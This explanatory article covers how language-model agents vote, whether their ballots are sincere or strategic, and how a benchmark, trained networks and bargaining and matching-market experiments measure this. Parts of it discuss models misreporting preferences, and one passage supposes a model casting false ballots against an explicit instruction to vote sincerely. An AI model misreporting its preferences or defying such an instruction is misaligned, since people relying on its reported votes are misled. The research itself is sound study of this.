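# Sincere and strategic voting by language-model agents

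## How a language model casts a vote, and what makes a ballot sincere or strategic

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Given a role, instructions and some way to act, it becomes an LLM agent, and one of the simplest things an agent can do is vote. Developers have several models vote on which of the models' answers to keep. Researchers have models vote in place of human subjects, and some writers have proposed agents that would vote for individual citizens. In each case the model writes its ballot as text, and a count of the ballots decides the outcome.

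Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual opinions into one decision, goes back to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France. A long-standing problem in the field is that voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their opinions. Theorists call a ballot sincere if it reports the voter's real opinion and strategic if it departs from that opinion to get a better outcome. Anyone who reads a tally of model votes as a summary of what the models favour, or of what their users want, is assuming that the ballots are sincere.

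### From prompt to tally

An LLM vote starts with a prompt that lists the options, explains the voting rule and specifies the answer format. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) reran a Zurich budgeting experiment with models as the voters and told them to write a "#" and a project number for each choice. Other prompts also give the model a ranking to treat as its own, the other voters' ballots, or a persona (a description of a person to vote as).

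The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, take this step apart. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the software usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The new token joins the text, and the computation runs again. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $t$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

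$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}}$$

Suppose a ballot depends on a single token, B or C, and B's score is higher by 1. The model votes for B 73 percent of the time at temperature 1, 88 percent at 0.5, and 62 percent at 2. The formula is undefined at zero, so at that setting software picks the highest-scoring token, and the vote should be B every time.

In practice it is B nearly every time. The same prompt can produce slightly different scores from run to run because of rounding in the hardware and because a provider's servers process many requests together. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts across models and graphics chips and reports that they matter only where several tokens have a substantial probability. So a vote with a 99 percent probability stays the same, while one near 50 percent can change between two identical runs. Experimenters also can't always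 choose the temperature. Claude 5 Sonnet, a 2026 Anthropic model, ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. And if a model reasons in writing before it votes, one different word early on can change the rest of the text, including the ballot. A single ballot is therefore one draw from a distribution, and experimenters need repeated runs to learn how a model tends to vote.

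Next, a parser (a small program) searches the text for the ballot. If the answer is "C is my favourite, but B is realistic, so B", a poorly designed parser would record C because it comes first, even though the vote is for B. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, specify a stricter procedure. A ranking must contain every option exactly once and nothing else. The parser skips an explanation only if the response clearly marks one final ballot, and two conflicting final ballots make the response invalid.

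The last step is the tally, where the treatment of invalid ballots can decide the result. If the parser can't read one ballot from a committee of five models, a 3–2 decision can become a 2–2 tie. Some systems ask the model again, which gives a second random draw only to voters whose first answer was unclear.

### Five voting rules and the problem of ties

The same opinions can elect different winners under different rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates this with 21 voters and four candidates. Three voters have the ranking A, B, C, D, from best to worst. Five have A, C, B, D; seven have B, D, C, A; and six have C, B, D, A. Here are the five rules that matter most for the LLM experiments, with the winner each would produce from these rankings:

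- Plurality voting counts only first choices, and the option with the most of them wins. A wins with 8, although 13 of the 21 voters put A last.
- Under approval voting each voter names any number of acceptable options, and the option with the most approvals wins. The result depends on where voters draw the line; if all of them approve their top two, B wins with 16.
- The Borda count gives an option points for its place on each ballot: with four options, 3 for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last. B wins with 44 points to 38 for C.
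- Instant-runoff voting removes the option with the fewest first choices, passes its ballots on to the next option listed on them, and repeats this until one option remains. D goes out, then C, and B beats A by 13 to 8.
- Copeland's rule compares every pair of options by majority vote and gives one point for a win and half a point for a tie. C beats each of the others head to head and wins.

None of these rules always yields a single winner, so each needs a way to break ties. Endriss (2024) points out in a lecture, *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, that ties can be unavoidable even with two voters and two options. If the voters disagree, no rule that treats both voters alike and both options alike can pick one winner. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues fix a priority order in advance, and the tied option highest in that order wins. In an instant runoff, the tied option lowest in the order is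 eliminated. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, instead choose among the tied options by a lottery with equal chances. The tie-breaking method matters because a single voter can change the result only in a very close election, which is also when ties occur.

### Sincere ballots and profitable manipulations

Write $f$ for the voting rule, $\succ_i$ for the true ranking of voter $i$, $b_i$ for that voter's sincere ballot and $P_{-i}$ for everybody else's ballots. Some other permitted ballot $q$ is a profitable manipulation if

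$$f(q, P_{-i}) \succ_i f(b_i, P_{-i})$$

A false ballot is a profitable manipulation if it elects an option that the voter truly prefers to the winner under its sincere ballot. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues use this definition in a benchmark that scores a model's ballot against every ballot it could have cast. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter has a profitable manipulation, however the voters rank the options.

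The simplest example uses plurality voting. Four other voters have cast two votes for A and two for B, ties go to A, and the model's true ranking is C, B, A. If the model votes for C, A and B tie and A wins, which is the model's last choice. If it votes for B, B wins 3 to 2. The model prefers B to A, so voting for B is a profitable manipulation. The model can't do better, because C can get at most one vote.

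Small changes to the set-up remove the incentive to cast a false ballot. If ties go to B, a sincere vote for C already elects B, so the model gains nothing by voting for B instead. If a lottery breaks ties, however, the model still gains from the false ballot, because it turns an even chance of B into a certainty. Under approval voting, if the other four voters approve only A or only B, the model can elect B by approving both C and B, which is consistent with its true ranking.

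Sincerity is hard to define for approval ballots. A ranking of C, B, A does not show whether the voter finds B acceptable, so approving C alone and approving both C and B are each consistent with it. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues adopt the convention that a sincere ballot approves the top half of the options, rounded up. This is reasonable and makes scoring possible, but a ballot can then count as insincere without misstating any preference.

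The definition is based on a ballot's results, although "strategic" describes a voter's purpose. A voter may misreport their preferences in the hope of a gain and get nothing, or a muddled ballot may improve the outcome by luck. Philosophers also disagree about how much is wrong with strategic voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts an argument by Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees that voting for a compromise, as the model does when it backs B, is a harmless form of manipulation. Their example is the supporters of Ralph Nader who voted for Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election to stop George W. Bush.

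Under the Borda count, a voter can help its favorite win by ranking a strong rival below options that it likes less and doesn't want elected. In a five-voter example from the encyclopedia's *Voting Methods*, C wins with 10 points and A comes second with 9. One voter, whose true ranking is A, C, B, D, then submits A, B, D, C instead. C drops to 8 points and A wins. Borda described his method as "intended for only honest men".

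### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that a better-designed rule cannot remove the problem. Their theorem concerns rules that accept every possible combination of rankings and meet these conditions:

- The rule is deterministic and always names exactly one winner.
- At least three options can win, each under some combination of ballots.
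- There is no dictator, that is, no voter whose favourite among those options wins whatever the others do.

No such rule is strategy-proof. Under every such rule, there is at least one combination of true rankings at which some voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. The theorem is about ranked ballots, but Gibbard proved a more general result that also covers approval ballots and other forms. If a rule has more than two possible outcomes, no dictator and no use of chance, a voter's best ballot will sometimes depend on how the others vote.

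Relaxing these conditions allows some voting rules to be strategy-proof. With two options, majority rule is strategy-proof because a vote against one's favourite can only help the other option. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is also strategy-proof, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and in that case the voter does best to have named its real favourite. Restricting preferences can help as well. When a group must agree on a number and every voter prefers values closer to its own ideal, electing the median proposal is strategy-proof. A voter whose ideal lies above the median gains nothing by naming a higher number, and naming a lower one can only move the result further from its ideal.

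Outside these exceptions, the theorem guarantees only that at least one opportunity for manipulation exists. Holliday and colleagues stress that this reveals little about how often a voter has an incentive to misreport or how hard such an opportunity is to recognise.

Mathematicians have proved quantitative versions of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which bound how often voters can manipulate. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) considers rules that treat all options alike and voters with random rankings. For $n$ voters and $q \geq 4$ options, it shows that some voter can manipulate with a probability of at least $10^{-4}\epsilon^2 n^{-3} q^{-30}$, where $\epsilon$ measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) covers three options and shows that even a random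 misreport by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, provided the rule is far from a dictatorship and from a two-option contest. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) drops the requirement that the rule treat options alike. These bounds matter to theorists because they shrink only polynomially as elections grow, so computational difficulty cannot prevent every manipulation. They are useless as estimates for a small committee, because with five voters and four options the first bound is below $10^{-24}$.

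For elections that small, it is better to count the cases. In a plurality election with five voters, three options, random rankings and a fixed tie-breaking order, a voter can gain from a false ballot in two situations if the other four vote sincerely. In the first, as in the example above, the others split 2–2 between the voter's second and last choices, and the tie goes to the last choice. In the second, they split 2–1–1 with the last choice ahead, and the tie-breaking order runs second choice, last choice, first choice. Together these situations make up 5 elections in 81, or about 6 percent. Real preferences are not random, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a test on randomly generated elections of this type would mostly give models cases where a false ballot gains nothing.

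Under some voting rules, finding a successful manipulation is computationally intractable in the worst case, but only when there are many options. With five options there are only 120 possible rankings, and a program can quickly try them all. A voter in a small committee more often lacks information about the other ballots. Holliday and colleagues trained more than 100,000 small neural networks (simple learning programs, not language models) to manipulate elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, giving them only partial information such as the winner of each head-to-head contest. The networks easily learned to exploit the Borda count but made little headway against instant-runoff voting, even though a manipulator who sees every ballot can gain quite a lot by exploiting it. How vulnerable a rule is therefore depends heavily on what the voters can see, which the designer of a committee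 with LLM agents decides when writing the prompt.

### Preference votes and judgment votes

Many ballots that LLM agents cast express a judgment about which option is correct, as when models vote on the solution to a mathematics problem. A vote on which park a city should build has no correct answer, so it expresses what the voter wants. Political philosophers make the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Joshua Cohen's account of voting as the expression of beliefs about correct policies, as opposed to personal preferences for policies.

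In a sincere preference vote, the voter reports what it wants, and in a sincere judgment vote, it reports what it believes. A judgment vote can be sincere and wrong, so comparing votes with the correct answers measures a model's accuracy but not its honesty. A voter can also cast a strategic judgment vote to help the group reach the right answer. In the plurality example, treated as a judgment vote, the model thinks C is probably right, B is less likely to be right, and A is almost certainly wrong. Voting for B then raises the chance that the committee gets the answer right, but the model misreports its belief by doing so.

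Many practical cases mix judgment and preference. "Which of these essays is best?" asks for a judgment, but there may be no answer key, and a model that votes for its own essay could be expressing either a belief about quality or an interest in winning. The wording of the prompt affects which of these the vote expresses. Yang and colleagues asked their models to choose "out of your personal interest", which makes the vote a statement of preference.

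### When is a ballot false?

Suppose an experimenter runs the plurality example and the model votes for B. Strategy is one explanation, but the same ballot could come about in several other ways:

- The model may have misunderstood the rule, for example by supposing that a vote for an option with no support so far is void.
- It may have a position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, and B may have stood in that place.
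- It may be playing a role. A prompt that casts the model as an expert on elections invites the clever move, whatever the model would do without the costume.
- It may be following others, since two votes for B are on display.

Sampling adds a fifth possibility, because a model that votes for C nine times in ten will still vote for B now and then.

Changing one feature at a time can separate some of these explanations. If the experimenter reorders the list and the votes move with the position, the cause is position bias. If ties go to B instead of A, the strategic reason to abandon C disappears while the two visible votes for B remain. A model that keeps choosing B is then probably doing something other than calculating, though this isn't certain, because voting for B doesn't worsen its outcome either. Misunderstanding is harder to isolate. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026),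 an experiment in which agents submitted rankings to a procedure that paired them with partners, found that misreports under one complicated procedure often left the agents worse off. The study could not determine whether these agents had misunderstood the rules or had gone wrong by reasoning too strategically.

To tell whether a ballot is sincere or strategic, the experimenter must know what the model truly prefers. A vote for B is insincere only if B is not the model's favourite, and the ballot alone doesn't show that. The experimenter can avoid this problem by using an assigned preference, which is a ranking written into the prompt. If the prompt states that the true ranking is C, B, A, a program can check whether the ballot matches.

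Assigning preferences to a model makes its votes harder to interpret. The preference is itself an instruction, so a ballot that departs from it may simply be a failure to follow instructions. But one of the prompts in the benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues tells the model to obtain the most preferred possible winner, so a model that casts a false ballot to do that is following instructions. Assigned preferences are thus a good way to test whether a model can manipulate a vote and which instructions lead it to do so. They are weaker evidence about how it would act on its own preferences, since it may have none about which option wins.

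A model's default leanings, the choices it favours when the prompt gives it no preference, bear more directly on that question, but an experimenter doesn't know them in advance. The experimenter has to estimate them, for example by asking the model many times to choose between pairs of options with no election at stake, and then compare the answers with the model's ballots. If the two differ, the model may have voted strategically, but it may also have reacted to the different question format or had no stable preference at all.

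A persona specifies only some of a voter's preferences. In the Zurich experiment, a persona could be a student from the north of the city with a strong preference for transport, which is far too little information to rank 24 projects. According to *ScioMind* (2026), which used LLM agents to simulate voters in the 2024 US presidential election, incomplete descriptions may leave such agents open to the model's own values and to biases in its training data. So when a persona's ballot looks wrong, the most likely explanation is often a poor guess about what the person wants. Calling the ballot false would require comparing it with a preference that nobody specified.

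## Measuring strategic voting against every possible ballot

When the experimenter assigns the preference and the election is small, a program can try every ballot the model could have cast. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' June 2026 benchmark does this with a program they call an oracle. The oracle first works out who wins if the model votes sincerely. It then tries each of the other permitted ballots, recounts the votes, and checks whether the new winner ranks higher in the model's assigned preferences. With at most 120 ballots to try, the check is quick and exact, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret the model's explanation or guess at its motives.

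The paper describes the benchmark's design and scoring and reports scores for three artificial voters that follow fixed rules. It has no results from language models and does not estimate them from other studies. As of early December 2026, nobody else appears to have published a run of the benchmark. The paper therefore explains what a study would have to measure to find out how often LLM agents vote strategically, but does not yet provide an answer.

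### One Borda election, six ballots

Take three options under the Borda count, with 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place. Two of the other voters submit the ranking B, A, C; one submits A, B, C; and one submits C, B, A. Ties go to A. The model's true ranking is A, B, C. Before the model votes, B has 6 points, A has 4 and C has 2. The model has six possible ballots:

| Model's ballot | A | B | C | Winner |
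|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (sincere) | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| B, A, C | 5 | 8 | 2 | B |
| B, C, A | 4 | 8 | 3 | B |
| C, A, B | 5 | 6 | 4 | B |
| C, B, A | 4 | 7 | 4 | B |

The sincere ballot elects B by 7 to 6. Moving B to last place takes one point from B, which produces a tie, and the tie-break elects A. Of the five false ballots, this is the only profitable manipulation, and it is optimal because A is the model's favourite.

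If ties went to B, all six ballots would elect B and the election would not be manipulable. A model that applied the usual Borda strategy but ignored the tie-breaking line in its prompt would cast the same ballot under either tie-breaking rule, but would gain from it only when ties did not go to B.

The benchmark also records how a manipulation affects the group. For each voter, it counts the options that voter ranks below the winner, then averages these counts across voters. The other four ballots are sincere in the benchmark, so the average is 1.4 if B wins and 1.2 if A wins. A manipulation can never raise this average under Borda, because Borda elects the option with the highest total when everyone votes sincerely, but it sometimes can under the other rules.

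### The elections and the prompts

The benchmark covers plurality, Borda, approval, instant-runoff and Copeland voting, with five voters and three, four or five options. A generator draws each voter's ranking uniformly at random. For each of the 15 combinations of rule and number of options, it keeps drawing until it has 20 manipulable elections and 20 non-manipulable ones, for a total of 600.

This balancing matters because manipulable elections can be rare. Under plurality with three options, 6 percent of draws are manipulable, so the generator needs about 320 draws to find 20 such elections. Because the designers fixed the manipulable share at one half, the results can't show how often opportunities for strategic voting arise in practice.

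Every prompt contains the options, the true ranking, the other four ballots, the rule and the tie-breaking order. Four versions differ in the framing:

- The sincere prompt asks the model to vote according to its true preferences.
- The strategic prompt allows any valid ballot and sets the goal of obtaining the most preferred possible winner.
- The civic prompt adds that honest voting is important for collective decision making.
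- The expert prompt casts the model as an expert in computational social choice and tells it to determine the ballot that gives the best achievable winner.

Four models answering four prompts on 600 elections would produce 9,600 ballots. The researchers registered their predictions in advance. They expect the strategic prompt to produce more profitable manipulations than the sincere one, and the expert prompt to produce even more. They expect the civic prompt to reduce pointless misreporting compared with the strategic prompt. They also predict models will manipulate plurality elections more successfully than instant runoffs.

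Two of the four prompts tell the model to win, one tells it to be truthful, and the civic one leans towards honesty, so none leaves the choice open. A fifth prompt that gave the same facts and only asked for a ballot would come closer to showing how a model votes when it isn't told how. A smaller problem is that the expert prompt changes both the role and the wording of the goal, so a higher score wouldn't show which change mattered.

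### Four rates

Let $\hat q$ be the ballot the model casts, $b$ its sincere ballot, $M$ the set of profitable manipulations in that election, and $M^*$ the ballots that elect the best winner the model can achieve. The benchmark then defines four rates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{discovery} &= P(\hat q \in M \mid M \neq \varnothing)\\
\text{optimal} &= P(\hat q \in M^* \mid M \neq \varnothing)\\
\text{near miss} &= P(\hat q \neq b,\ \hat q \notin M \mid M \neq \varnothing)\\
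\text{false} &= P(\hat q \neq b \mid M = \varnothing)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first three rates use only the manipulable elections. The discovery rate is the share in which the model's ballot gets it a better winner than its sincere ballot would, and the optimal rate is the share in which it gets the best winner available. The near-miss rate is the share in which the model departs from its sincere ballot and gains nothing. The false manipulation rate uses the other 300 elections and is the share in which the model misreports its preferences even though no misreport could help.

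In the Borda example, the ballot A, C, B would count as both a discovery and an optimal manipulation, and the four useless false ballots would count as near misses. "Near miss" is too generous a term, because it covers any unsuccessful departure from the sincere ballot, even one that elects the model's last choice.

The definition of a misreport also includes some harmless departures from the sincere ballot. Under plurality, the benchmark asks for a complete ranking even though only first place counts. A model that keeps its true favourite on top and reorders the rest is therefore recorded as a near miss or a false manipulation, although its vote is unchanged. Under approval voting, the top-half convention would give a model that always approved only its favourite a false manipulation rate of 100 percent. Anyone who runs the benchmark should report these harmless departures separately.

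Invalid ballots count as neither manipulations nor misreports, and the benchmark reports their rate separately. This is cautious, but it can make a model look honest when it has failed to answer. The registered settings limit each reply to 256 tokens, and a model that reasons in writing could use those up before giving its ballot. The prompts also require models to output only the ballot. A low discovery rate under these settings would therefore be weak evidence that a model can't manipulate. A model that can write and run a short program could easily try all 120 ballots.

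### What random ballots achieve

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues ran three artificial voters through all 600 elections. The first always votes sincerely, so it scores zero on every rate. The second uses the oracle's answers, so it finds the best manipulation in every manipulable election and never misreports in the others. The third picks a valid ballot at random. In the manipulable elections, it finds a profitable manipulation 22 percent of the time and an optimal one 21 percent of the time, and has a near miss 71 percent of the time. It also misreports in 93 percent of the elections where misreporting can't gain anything.

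The 93 percent comes from counting the possible ballots. A random ranking differs from the sincere one five times in six with three options, 23 times in 24 with four, and 119 times in 120 with five. These rates average 92.8 percent, and approval ballots give almost the same figure. A model that scored near 93 percent would misreport its preferences about as often as a voter that ignores them.

The 22 percent figure is more useful because it shows how easily a careless ballot can look strategic. About 24 percent of the random voter's misreports in manipulable elections succeed. If a model's misreports succeed about that often, its occasional gains may well be luck. A much higher success rate, together with few misreports in the other 300 elections, would be good evidence of calculation. The comparison is rough because real mistakes are not uniformly random. For example, a model might swap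 two neighbouring options by mistake rather than shuffle the whole list.

Random misreporting also sometimes backfires. In the manipulable elections, the best available ballot improves the winner by 1.26 places on average, while the random voter gains only 0.05 places because the harmful ballots nearly cancel out the helpful ones.

A low discovery rate can mean that the model is mostly voting sincerely or that it is misreporting its preferences without success. The near-miss rate distinguishes the two, because near misses are rare in the first case and common in the second. The researchers read a score below the random voter's as a failure to exploit the available ballots. That makes sense under the strategic prompt, but under the sincere prompt the right score is zero.

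The random voter's results differ a good deal from rule to rule:

| Rule | Random ballots that gain | Misreports that gain nothing | Average gain from the best ballot, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 27% | 66% | 1.32 |
| Borda | 13% | 80% | 1.32 |
| Approval | 19% | 74% | 1.10 |
| Instant runoff | 30% | 63% | 1.32 |
| Copeland | 22% | 71% | 1.25 |

In a plurality election, a voter who wants a particular better option to win must rank it first. A random ranking does this with probability 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5, depending on the number of options. These average 26 percent, and the remaining percentage point comes from elections where more than one option would be an improvement. A random ranking is less likely to improve the result under Borda because the order of the lower places also matters.

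Guessing works slightly better under instant-runoff voting than under plurality, which complicates the prediction that models will find plurality easier to manipulate. The samples are also small for this comparison. Each model faces 300 manipulable elections in total under each prompt, so the margin of error is at most about 6 percentage points. It faces only 60 for each voting rule, so the margin of error on a difference between two rules can reach 18 points.

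### Networks trained to manipulate

Holliday and colleagues also measured how hard manipulation is, but they trained their voters to manipulate and gave them only limited information about the ballots. Each small neural network received numbers for how much the voter valued each candidate and one kind of summary of the election, such as the number of first choices for each candidate, the winner of each head-to-head contest, or just the candidate who would win if everyone voted sincerely. The network then gave every possible ranking a probability, and training rewarded it for favouring the rankings that would have served the voter best. To score a trained network, the researchers submitted its most probable ranking and divided the voter's gain over a sincere vote by the difference in value between the voter's best and worst candidates.

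The experiments covered eight voting rules, 26 network sizes and three ways of generating preferences. With two of the three ways of generating preferences, sufficiently large networks learned to gain from voting strategically under all eight rules when given only the winner of each head-to-head matchup, though the gains varied enormously. First-choice totals were much less useful. With six candidates, networks given only those totals could exploit plurality, could barely exploit Borda, and could not exploit the other six rules.

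The networks exploited Borda more easily than instant-runoff voting, and smaller networks could learn to manipulate Borda than some of the other rules. Under instant-runoff voting, networks that knew only the sincere winner still obtained 30 to 40 percent of what a manipulator who saw every ballot could gain. Minimax and Split Cycle, which both elect any candidate who beats every other candidate head to head, were the most resistant rules overall.

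The networks did better under Borda than under instant-runoff, whereas the random voter's ballots succeed more than twice as often under instant-runoff. These results are compatible because the random voter's figure measures how many ballots work in an election already selected as manipulable, while the networks had to do well on average over all elections, without seeing the ballots. The networks probably did better under Borda because it has a strategy that needs little information, which is to rank the strongest rival last. Under instant-runoff, the effect of a false ballot depends on the order in which options are eliminated, and a summary often does not show that order.

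Hidden information protected instant-runoff voting from the networks, but the benchmark shows a language model everything. A model that calculates correctly should therefore do equally well under both rules. One that relies on familiar tricks might do better under Borda, where it can bury a rival, or under plurality, where it can abandon a hopeless favourite. The networks' results are a poor guide to how an LLM agent will perform, because the networks were trained on huge numbers of elections with the answers supplied, whereas the agent reads a description of the rule once. Nor can their results show whether an agent would be willing to manipulate, since the networks were rewarded only for manipulating.

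### The nearest tests of language models

Two experiments have had language models cast binding votes with something at stake for the voter. In both, the sincere vote was also the voter's best option.

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a different group, with instructions to win that group as high a payoff as possible. One copy picked a single offer, and then all three voted on it. If anyone voted no, every group received a fallback payoff. Of the 120 offers, 83 would have lost one group points, and that group's representative vetoed all of them. The other 37 offers helped every group, and all of them passed.

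That is a perfect record, but the model was selected for the experiment by a preliminary test. Ali required at least 23 correct decisions out of 24, including a no vote on each of six losing offers where the model's vote was decisive. A smaller model scored 22 and was excluded. Each voter also saw its own payoff from the offer next to the fallback. Because the ballot had only yes and no, voting against its own preference could never have helped a voter. The experiment therefore shows that a selected model can vote for its assigned interest when it is shown the comparison.

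The proposers' behaviour is more informative about strategy. The proposers were copies of the same model and knew that an offer needed three yes votes. In one game, the fallback paid the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The proposer offered a plan worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second representative vetoed it. Another plan would have paid 57, 47 and 50, which beats the fallback for everyone, including the proposer. Proposers made offers like this, which were bound to be vetoed, in 54 of 60 games. The number fell to 29 when the prompt also showed how many groups would gain from each plan. Strategic voters have to predict how others will vote, and the model mostly failed to predict the other two votes, even though it voted flawlessly on its own payoff.

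*Reproducing the “Flip a Coin or Vote” experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o* (Hutschemaekers, 2024), an older master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, had OpenAI's models play a laboratory game originally played by people. Groups of three decided whether to carry out a project that was worth a different amount, positive or negative, to each member. Under one procedure, each member reported a number for the project's value to them, and the project went ahead if the sum was above zero. Side payments then charged or compensated each player for the expected effect of its report on the others, which made honest reporting the best strategy as long as the others were honest too.

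GPT-4o reported its true value 94 percent of the time on average, compared with 68 percent for the human players. It almost never claimed to favour a project that would cost it money, or to oppose one that would earn it money. Hutschemaekers concludes that the model assumed the other players would behave rationally, and its written explanations do refer to rational behaviour. But the design rewards truthfulness, so a model that was honest out of habit would have produced the same reports. The manipulable half of the benchmark can separate honesty from good calculation, because there they require different ballots.

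Models know some voting theory. Peters (2026), in *Social Choice Quiz Results*, gave models 25 multiple-choice questions in a single prompt. Scores ranged from 5 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 20 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In ten of eleven runs, the model correctly answered that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which guarantees that opportunities for manipulation exist, applies to elections with three candidates. Knowing this doesn't show that a model can find the right ballot in a given election, or that it would cast it.

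Some researchers assume that language models don't vote strategically. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested a scheme that rewards strategic human voters for truthful reports, and concluded that it fits models poorly, partly because they "are not strategic agents". That is plausible for Liu's task, in which four models judged code review items and had no obvious interest in the verdict. Extending the claim to LLM voters in general would require the kind of evidence that the benchmark could supply.

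### Full information, five voters and borrowed preferences

Human voters rarely see everyone else's ballot before they vote. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that voters may have less incentive to misreport their preferences when they lack information about the others' preferences or about the voting rule. Under plurality, for example, a voter with any of a large class of beliefs about the others does best to name its real favourite. The paper adds that a designer often can't guarantee that voters will lack this information, just as obscurity can't guarantee computer security.

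Full information can be realistic for committees of models. If a system polls five models in turn and passes along the earlier votes, the last voter gets exactly the information the benchmark provides. If the models vote at the same time, the benchmark overstates their opportunities to vote strategically. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues suggest an extension in which the model receives probabilities for the other ballots and the program scores the model's expected result. The summaries used by Holliday and colleagues would also work and would allow a direct comparison with the networks.

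Five voters are far too few to represent a public election, where a single ballot almost never changes the result. Five is a realistic size for a committee of models, but such a committee is unlikely to have random preferences. When models largely agree, the vote will seldom be close enough for one of them to change the result.

The main design also lets only one voter manipulate while the other four vote sincerely. A committee made up of copies of one model probably wouldn't behave that way, because if one copy finds a manipulation, the others are likely to find it too. In the Borda example, two voters have the true ranking A, B, C and two have B, A, C. Suppose all four put their main rival last, while the fifth votes C, B, A sincerely. A then gets 4 points, B gets 5 and C wins with 6, although four of the five voters like C least. The benchmark's appendix describes a version with several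 manipulators, but it looks for joint ballots that leave no member of the group worse off. It would not score independent manipulations that backfire when combined, as these do.

The assigned rankings are also limited because they give a model the order of its preferences but not their strength, which presumably matters to people who vote strategically. The strategic and expert prompts reveal little about a model's inclination to manipulate, since they ask for manipulation. The sincere prompt is a stricter test. If a model given that prompt cast false ballots that improved the outcome under its assigned ranking, and did so much more often than chance would produce, it would be going against an explicit instruction for the sake of a ranking it had received in the same message.

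## Do models misreport when it pays? Evidence from matching markets and advice games

Researchers have tested language models in two other settings with tests similar to the ballot benchmark. In a matching market, each agent submits a ranking of schools or employers, and a fixed procedure assigns the places. In an advice game, an agent knows a fact that a listener doesn't and sends a message about it, and the listener acts on the message. In both settings, as in a vote, the agent can report something false. Because the experimenter assigned the preferences and knows the procedure, they can calculate what the agent gains from a false report.

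The parallel with voting is imperfect. A vote produces one result for everybody, while a matching procedure assigns each agent its own place, so an agent's report changes its own outcome far more often than a voter's ballot does. An advice game has no procedure for combining reports. It is closer to a judgment vote in which one committee member knows the answer and has a stake in it.

### Three students and three procedures

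Suppose three students compete for three schools with one place each. School Z takes anyone, and the other two rank the students by priority.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ranking | Y | X | Z |
| Ben's ranking | X | Y | Z |
| Carla's ranking | X | Y | Z |
| Priorities at X | Ana | Carla | Ben |
| Priorities at Y | Ben | Ana | Carla |

Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, keeps every admission provisional until the end:

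1. Ana applies to Y, and Ben and Carla apply to X. X provisionally admits Carla and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to Y, where he has priority over Ana, so Y rejects Ana.
3. Ana applies to X, where she has priority over Carla, so X rejects Carla.
4. Carla applies to Y, which keeps Ben. She then applies to Z and gets in.

Ana ends up at X, Ben at Y and Carla at Z. Ben did not hurt his chances at Y by trying X first, because Y still considered him on equal terms afterwards. This is the intuition behind the theorem that deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students.

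The Boston mechanism, named after the city whose schools used it, makes each admission final at once. In the first round Y admits Ana and X admits Carla. Both schools are then full, and Ben goes to Z. If he ranks Y first instead, Y admits him ahead of Ana, and he gets his second choice rather than his last. Like a plurality voter whose favourite candidate can't win, Ben wastes his first place if he ranks honestly, because he can't get into X.

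Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) is designed to remove a kind of waste from the first procedure. Carla's provisional place at X started the chain of rejections that cost Ana and Ben their first choices, and Carla lost the place anyway. EADA finds such cases. Here it deletes X from Carla's list and runs the procedure again, so Ana gets Y, Ben gets X, and Carla still gets Z. But the change means the procedure is no longer strategy-proof. No student in this small market could gain from a false ranking, but in some larger ones a student can, although working out how is hard.

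### Honest under deferred acceptance, much less so under Boston

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, from June 2026, tested GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as applicants in markets with five applicants and five places. The researchers wrote five sets of preferences and presented each as a job market, a high-school admission and a nursery-school allocation. They ran every combination 100 times under each of five procedures, for 15,000 markets in all. They let every agent see everyone's preferences and priorities because this makes strategic misreporting easiest.

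In the two sets of preferences where agents can gain from a false ranking under EADA, they ranked truthfully 95 percent of the time under deferred acceptance and 87 percent under EADA. They ranked truthfully far less often under the Boston mechanism. The paper plots those rates without giving an average and calls them "prominently low".

In the matching markets, the same models with the same assigned preferences stopped reporting truthfully under a rule that rewards misreporting, which a fixed habit of honesty can't explain. This contrast is more informative than GPT-4o's honesty in the game that Hutschemaekers reproduced, where habit and calculation would have led to the same reports.

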